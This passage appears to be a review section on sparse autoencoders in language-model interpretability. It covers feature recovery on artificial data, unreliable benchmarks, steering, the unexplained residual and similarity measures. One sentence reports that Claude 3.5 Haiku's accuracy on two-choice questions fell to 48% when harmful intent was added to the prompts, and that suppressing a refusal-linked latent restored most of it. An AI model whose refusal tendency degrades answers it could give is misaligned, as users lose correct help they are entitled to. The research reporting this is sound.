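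It's debatable whether this is a mistake. The activations contain no evidence that colour and shape are separate features, because four features for the four combinations, active one at a time, would produce exactly the same data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly argues that, without further assumptions, no method based only on reconstruction can reliably separate features that always occur together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that even with a known dictionary, different sparse combinations of its directions can produce the same activation if the directions overlap too much.

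This defence fails if the strengths of the colour and the shape vary independently, for example if each is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The activations then fill a square, and their horizontal and vertical coordinates are independent and non-Gaussian, so ICA could recover the two axes. But the average L1 penalty is still lower for the diagonals (0.94) than for the true features (1), so minimising it selects the wrong axes.

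A diagonal dictionary needs two latents to represent an input that contains only a colour or only a shape. If more than about 22% of inputs are of this kind, a dictionary of the true features has the lower penalty. Whether an SAE separates two features can therefore depend on how often each occurs alone.

### Recovery when the true features are known

The examples so far each isolate one problem, but the artificial data of *SynthSAEBench*, introduced earlier, combine them. The 16,384 features fire with probabilities ranging from 0.0005 to 0.4. About two thirds of them belong to 128 trees, in which at most one child of each parent can fire at a time. The generator also adds weaker random correlations between features.

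The SAEs have only one latent for every four features, so we should expect hedging as well as absorption. Besides the F1 scores described earlier, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how well the SAEs recovered the feature directions. They paired latents with features one to one and averaged the cosine similarities of their directions, choosing the pairing that maximised this average. They trained each design at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds per value.

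Matryoshka SAEs did best on both direction recovery and F1 score, while matching pursuit did poorly on both despite its accurate reconstructions. A higher L0 made the SAEs miss fewer active features but fire wrongly more often, as it did for the first-letter latents in Gemma.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also varied the strength of the random correlations. Stronger correlations slightly lowered the F1 scores and raised the explained variance of every design except Matryoshka, where unused latents seemed to interfere. Hedging would produce this pattern, but the effect was small. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that the parent–child relations and the overlap between feature directions mattered more. Since the standard data contain all three, we can't attribute the gap between the best SAEs (an F1 score of 0.88) and linear classifiers (0.97) to any one of them.

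The data also satisfy the linear representation hypothesis exactly, so the errors can't come from nonlinear features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that SAE designs that fail here are unlikely to succeed on a language model. But they had to choose the number of features, the strength of the correlations and the depth of the trees without knowing the values for any real model. The benchmark is therefore more useful for finding weaknesses in SAE designs than for predicting how often a latent in a language model will be wrong.

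## Evidence about what the recovered features encode

Researchers can compare an SAE's latents directly with the true features when the data are artificial, but for language models they rely on indirect tests. Some of these tests show only that a layer contains certain information, while others show something about how the model uses it.

### Four claims and the tests they need

Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale. The table condenses this scale to the four claims researchers most often make about recovered features.

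| Claim | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A property can be read out | The activations reveal whether a text mentions December | A classifier succeeds on new texts |
| A latent matches the property | One latent represents "mentions December" | The latent fires on texts about December and few others, and random directions do worse |
| Changing the latent changes behaviour | Raising the latent makes the model write about December | An intervention, with checks for side effects |
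| The latent explains a computation | The model uses the latent to work out the next month | Correct predictions about interventions that played no part in building the explanation |

Successfully reading a property from a layer's activations doesn't show that the model uses it, because later layers may ignore that information. An intervention on one feature can also produce the expected effect through a different feature, because moving an activation along one feature's direction changes the readout of every feature whose direction overlaps with it.

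### Reading out a property

The obvious way to detect a named property with labelled examples is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the activations. A classifier trained on SAE latents might do better when labels are scarce or unreliable, since the SAE has already learned from a large amount of unlabelled text. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* with few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. Shi and colleagues report that the SAE classifiers beat logistic regression on some datasets but did worse on average in all four settings. Combining them with ordinary classifiers didn't consistently help.

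Wu and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result with 500 concepts in two sizes of Gemma 2. Linear probes and difference-in-means directions were among the best detectors, and all five supervised methods they tested on small artificial datasets beat SAE latents. For the smaller model, they had to use an SAE trained on a different version of it, which may have worsened the SAE's results.

The usual reply is that a probe can find only properties someone has thought to look for, whereas an SAE can reveal properties nobody has named. This is a fair point about both studies, which fixed their concepts in advance. The case for using SAEs to detect known properties is still weak, and their advantage in discovering new ones has not been measured.

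Games give a better test of discovery, because the state of the board is known. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on a transformer that had learned from records of chess games, and used the latents to reconstruct the board. The best SAEs scored 0.85, compared with 0.01 for SAEs trained on a transformer with random weights and 0.98 for linear probes. The latents therefore reflected what the network had learned about chess, although they missed some of the information that the probes recovered.

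### Finding latents that match concepts

The best-known positive evidence is *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), in which Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model released in March of that year. The SAEs had from 1 million to 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance.

One latent in the largest SAE responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was the most active latent on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. Another latent fired on division by zero and on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on a misspelled word in ordinary English.

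Latents like these are not just copies of neurons. In a random sample, 82% of latents had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in any earlier layer.

Templeton and colleagues asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well about a thousand texts that activated each latent fitted its description. Texts that strongly activated a latent fitted well, and those that weakly activated it fitted less well. The researchers found it harder to measure whether a latent fires whenever its concept is present, so these ratings can't rule out absorption.

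The dictionaries were also incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of them. A concept was more likely to have its own latent if it appeared more often in the training text. The chance reached 50% at a frequency slightly below 1/K, where K is the number of live latents. At that rate, an SAE would need about a billion live latents to have an even chance of including one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

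#### Random directions can look meaningful

Strongly activating examples are weaker evidence of what a feature encodes than they seem. In an experiment described by Shi and colleagues, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) showed people the sentences that most activated individual neurons in the language model BERT. People found a pattern in 80% of these sets, compared with 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of sets of random sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to have something in common.

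Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether the standard scores for SAEs have the same weakness. They trained SAEs on language models with one of three restrictions. The first fixed the decoder directions at their random starting values, and the second fixed the encoder at its random starting values. The third let each decoder direction move only as long as its cosine similarity with its starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above.

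| Measure | Ordinary SAEs | Restricted SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A high score on these measures is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has learned the right directions. An SAE with a frozen decoder can still learn when each latent should fire, however, and the 0.8 limit lets directions turn substantially towards features. A direction that starts perpendicular to a feature can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it while keeping a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in a layer of this size typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

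Shi and colleagues add that some tests separate the restricted SAEs from the trained ones. When the probes could use five latents instead of one, the restricted SAEs fell 3 to 8% behind. In an experiment by Makelov and colleagues (2025), an SAE with a frozen decoder was much worse than trained ones at controlling how GPT-2 Small completes sentences about two people. The causal-editing result is also less general than it appears in the table, because both groups scored close to 0.5 in two of the three layers tested.

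Korznikov and colleagues also tested ordinary SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, of which about 20 were active at a time. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and the correct L0. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8, while a TopK SAE recovered 99.9%. When feature frequencies varied widely, as they do in text, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs 7 to 9%, almost all of them common features.

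Correlation can't explain these failures, since the features were independent, but heavy compression may explain some of them. For these data, k ln(d/k) is about 102, slightly more than the layer's width of 100, so the layer is near the limit beyond which even sparse optimisation can't recover the feature values. For *SynthSAEBench*, where SAEs did better, k ln(d/k) is about 210 and the width is 768. TopK's success shows that the equally common features were recoverable, so the test still clearly shows that good reconstruction is possible with the wrong dictionary. The percentages may not apply to a less compressed layer.

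#### Different random seeds

If SAEs recovered a model's features, two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random seeds should find the same directions. Shi and colleagues review studies with conflicting results on how often this happens. Leask and colleagues (2025) trained two SAEs with 3,072 latents each, and 94% of the latents in one had a counterpart in the other with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Braun and colleagues (2024) also found good agreement for SAEs trained to reconstruct activations, but not for those trained only to preserve the model's output.

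Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) examined which latents reappear from one run to the next. The stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text and had little effect individually, but as a group they occupied much the same subspace in each run.

A linear autoencoder has a similar ambiguity, since training determines its subspace but not the directions of its hidden units. Gerasimov and colleagues likewise interpret their result as different choices of axes for the same information. If they are right, the SAE may still have found something real despite the instability. But a description of one unstable latent may apply only to one training run.

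Training runs can also agree closely because they start from the same initial dictionary. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found that this explained the reported stability of one design, the archetypal SAE. Its advantage disappeared when the runs had independent starting points.

#### Which benchmarks to trust

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested the measures in *SAEBench*, in part by running each one five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, two single scores must differ by about 3.93s for the difference to be significant at the 95% level. The table gives this threshold for several measures. RAVEL, the benchmark behind the causal-editing scores above, tests whether changing latents can change one attribute of an entity without affecting others.

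| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing with 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing with 5 datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, causal effect | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

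By this standard, the 0.03 gap between ordinary and restricted SAEs is probably real for automated interpretability but could be noise for sparse probing. This is only a rough guide because the thresholds come from a different SAE.

A measure can give repeatable results without measuring what it is meant to. Chanin tested for this by training 35 SAEs on data from *SynthSAEBench* and comparing their scores with how well they had recovered the known features. Spurious correlation removal, which tests whether removing latents makes a biased classifier less biased, failed the test. When the usual 10 latents were removed, a perfect dictionary scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, and when many were removed, scores fell as the match with the true features improved. Shi and colleagues report that standard sparse probing accuracy was above 0.99 for all the dictionaries, although their average cosine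 similarity with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation also both gave lower scores as training continued, with 500 latents removed. Chanin recommends using neither. This weakens some evidence in earlier sections, because the comparison of ICA with SAEs and the search for a balance between hedging and absorption both relied partly on targeted probe perturbation.

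The 113-dataset version of sparse probing was the most reliable measure overall. Automated interpretability and RAVEL are harder to judge because they need real text or a real language model and so can't be checked against artificial features. Reconstruction error distinguished between SAEs best, but the restricted SAEs show that an SAE can reconstruct well without the right directions.

Small improvements are especially hard to detect. Chanin compared four versions of a Matryoshka SAE using 34 measures, counting different settings separately. Only seven distinguished the versions with confidence, and four of those measured reconstruction. The measures' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 for very different SAEs, but only 0.08 for these similar ones. A slightly better result from one run and one measure is therefore weak evidence of progress.

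### Changing behaviour

Templeton and colleagues changed the behaviour of Claude 3 Sonnet by holding a latent at a fixed value while the model ran. Setting the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its highest normal value made the model describe itself as the bridge. Raising the latent for code errors made the model report an error in correct code, and setting that latent to a large negative value made the model fail to report a real error. Raising a latent for addition made the model give 3 as the result of a function that multiplies 1 by 2.

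These interventions provide stronger evidence than activating examples because Templeton and colleagues chose the descriptions before they saw the effects. But they also picked the examples and adjusted the strength of each intervention by hand, so the results show that such effects are possible, not that they are typical.

Wu and colleagues tested steering more systematically. They rated each method from 0 to 2 on a scale that combined how well the output expressed the concept, how fluent it was and whether it followed the instructions. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored highest, at 0.894, followed by fine-tuning methods. Rank-one representation fine-tuning, which learns to change the activations along a single direction, scored 0.543, compared with 0.239 for difference-in-means and 0.165 for SAE latents.

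Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied that the SAEs had suffered from a poor choice of latents, because Wu and colleagues had relied on automatic labels to decide which latent represented each concept. When labelled examples guided the choice, SAE steering performed almost as well as a standard fine-tuning method, though still worse than prompting. The low score therefore reflects the labelling of latents as much as the directions themselves. However, choosing latents this way requires labelled data, and avoiding that requirement was the main attraction of SAEs.

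The strongest recent results come from narrower tasks. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise professions from a model's activations, using examples in which gender predicted the profession perfectly. They then removed the latents that a person judged irrelevant to profession. In Pythia-70M, accuracy for the worst-performing group rose from 24% to 76% on balanced data. Removing the same number of random latents changed nothing, which is good evidence that the chosen latents carried the unwanted information. In Gemma 2 2B, accuracy for the worst-performing group rose from 18% to only 50%, and a classifier based on hand-chosen keywords reached 87%.

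A single latent can also have a large effect on a model's accuracy. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of November 2025 reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-choice questions in a set, but only 48% after the researchers added harmful intent to the prompts. Suppressing one latent linked to refusal restored accuracy to 93%. The update did not include a broad test of side effects.

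Steering SAE latents can have serious side effects. Cassano and colleagues (2026) studied methods that use SAEs to erase concepts from image generators. Steering produced visible artefacts in 43 to 61% of images, compared with 1 to 2% without it. In this study, the latents were better at locating a concept than at controlling it. When the researchers used them only to find the parts of an image that contained the concept, and replaced those parts in another way, one method's artefact rate fell from 57% to 16%.

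### Explaining a computation

The hardest claim to support is that latents explain how a model reaches its output. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a text in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by the words "John feels". They measured how each latent affected the probability of "sad" relative to "happy". Of the two latents with the largest effects, one responded to a wish to be alone and the other to sadness, which suggests that the model infers John's mood from what he says.

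Larger explanations combine many latents into a circuit, a network of latents that affect one another. Marks and colleagues found that about 100 latents could account for most of Pythia-70M's ability to match verbs with their subjects, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. However, these circuits also included the SAEs' errors in reconstructing the activations. Removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model, so part of the explanation depended on errors that nobody had interpreted.

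A good explanation should also predict the effects of interventions that weren't used to build it. Anthropic tested this in its *Circuits Updates* of May 2026, using groups of three to five latents that had similar activating examples but different effects. A language model had to work out which latent in each group would steer a given prompt. From the activating examples alone, it scored 0.457 on a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Its score improved to 0.381 when it could also see which later latents each candidate influenced, and to 0.355 with all the available information.

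The result is preliminary because there were only ten groups, but it suggests that we learn little about what a latent does from knowing what makes it fire, at least when choosing among several similar latents. Knowing the latent's connections helps, but not enough to make the predictions reliable.

### The unexplained residual

The part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct, h − ĥ, is sometimes called dark matter. If it consisted only of features that the SAE had not yet learned, a large enough dictionary should eliminate it. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, however, the unexplained share of variance for an SAE with K latents roughly follows

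0.186 + 2.708 K^(−0.317)

This formula gives 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for about a million, and it never falls below 18.6%. The 18.6% limit is an extrapolation, so it doesn't prove that larger SAEs will stop improving.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found that much of the residual is predictable. They trained a linear map to predict the residual vector from the original activation, and it explained 15 to 72% of the variance in the average coordinate, depending on the SAE. The squared length of the residual was easier to predict, with 70 to 95% of its variance explained. Larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones.

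Missing features would make part of an SAE's residual linearly predictable from h. If the SAE has no latent for feature i, the term f_i w_i stays in the residual, and a linear map can predict it to the extent that f_i is linearly readable from h. Engels and colleagues checked that the map was not mainly correcting for shrinkage.

The part of an SAE's error that a linear map can't predict seems to differ from the predictable part. In the middle layers, its size stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew at a fixed L0. New SAEs trained on it reconstructed it less well than SAEs trained on the predictable part, and their latents were harder to interpret. Both parts damaged the model's predictions in proportion to their size, so the unpredictable part is not just harmless noise. Searching for better coefficients with the same dictionary reduced it only slightly, so the SAE's simple encoder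 is not the main cause.

Later work suggests two other sources of the residual. A curved feature, such as a position on a circle, needs many latents if each one covers only a short stretch. Bhalla and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where reconstructions of such features kept improving long after the latents outnumbered the dimensions the features occupied. The activations may also contain a dense component, which no sparse code can describe efficiently. Neither explanation yet accounts for the whole residual.

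The size of the residual also doesn't show how much it affects the model's behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) constructed directions according to how strongly they influence a model's output, and used 16 of them to approximate a concept's vector. The approximation captured only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance, but swapping it for the corresponding part of another concept's vector put the second concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest of the vector did so in only 5%. Shi and colleagues note that the study used a private model and that nobody has replicated it. If the result holds more widely, an SAE could explain most of the variance and still miss what most affects the model's behaviour.

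Circuit studies measure the residual's influence directly. Ameisen and colleagues (2025) replaced the MLP sublayers of an 18-layer model with transcoders whose latents could write to several layers. Measured along paths through the network, about 61% of the input's influence on the output passed only through latents, and the other 39% passed through reconstruction errors at some point. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the share that passed only through latents was 37%.

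### Why networks with the same features can look dissimilar

Researchers often compare two networks by giving them the same inputs and measuring the similarity of their activations. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual scores depend on how the networks compress their features as well as on which features they have.

Suppose two layers store the same d features with encoders W_A and W_B, and that the features are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. Let G_A = W_AᵀW_A and G_B = W_BᵀW_B be the matrices of inner products between feature directions. For large samples, a common score called linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) equals

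tr(G_A G_B) / √(tr(G_A²) tr(G_B²))

Representational similarity analysis, another common method, has the same limit. It gives two layers a score of 1 if they arrange their features in the same way, even if one is a rotation of the other. The score is lower if different features overlap in one layer than in the other.

For example, two networks could each store four rare features in two dimensions. Network A stores features 1 and 2 in opposite directions along one axis, and features 3 and 4 in opposite directions along the other. Network B instead pairs feature 1 with feature 3, and feature 2 with feature 4. A ReLU decoder can recover all four features from either network with little error. But the nonzero entries of G_A and G_B overlap only on the diagonal, so the score is 4/8 = 0.5.

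Two wider networks could instead give each feature its own dimension. One stores features 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the other stores features 1, 2, 3 and 5. They share only three of their four features, but their similarity score is 0.75, which is higher than the score for the networks with identical features. Liu and colleagues found the same reversal in simulations with random encoders.

For two independent random encoders that compress d features into m dimensions, the expected score is about m/(m + d). With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, it is only about 0.09, even though both layers store exactly the same features. This may partly explain why small models tend to score lower than large ones, since they have to compress more.

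Independent random encoders are an extreme case, and correlated features can make networks more alike. If two linear autoencoders with tied weights both learn the principal subspace, their activations differ only by a rotation, and their similarity score is 1 regardless of how much they compress. Layers that use correlation to save space should therefore look more similar than layers that use sparsity, because sparsity leaves more freedom in which features overlap. Consistent with this, experiments by Stevinson and colleagues found that correlations in the data could make separately trained networks arrange their features alike.

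A low similarity score is thus weak evidence that two networks represent different things. Comparing recovered features would be a more direct test. Liu and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to compress the same known features, starting from different seeds. As the layers became narrower, a linear map from one network's activations predicted the other's less accurately. But the features recovered from one network predicted the other's activations almost perfectly until the layers were too narrow for accurate recovery.

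Liu and colleagues also compared pretrained vision and language models and found that SAE latents gave higher similarity scores than raw activations. We would expect this if the models share features but compress them differently. The result is not conclusive, because an SAE also discards part of each activation, and the models might differ in the discarded parts.
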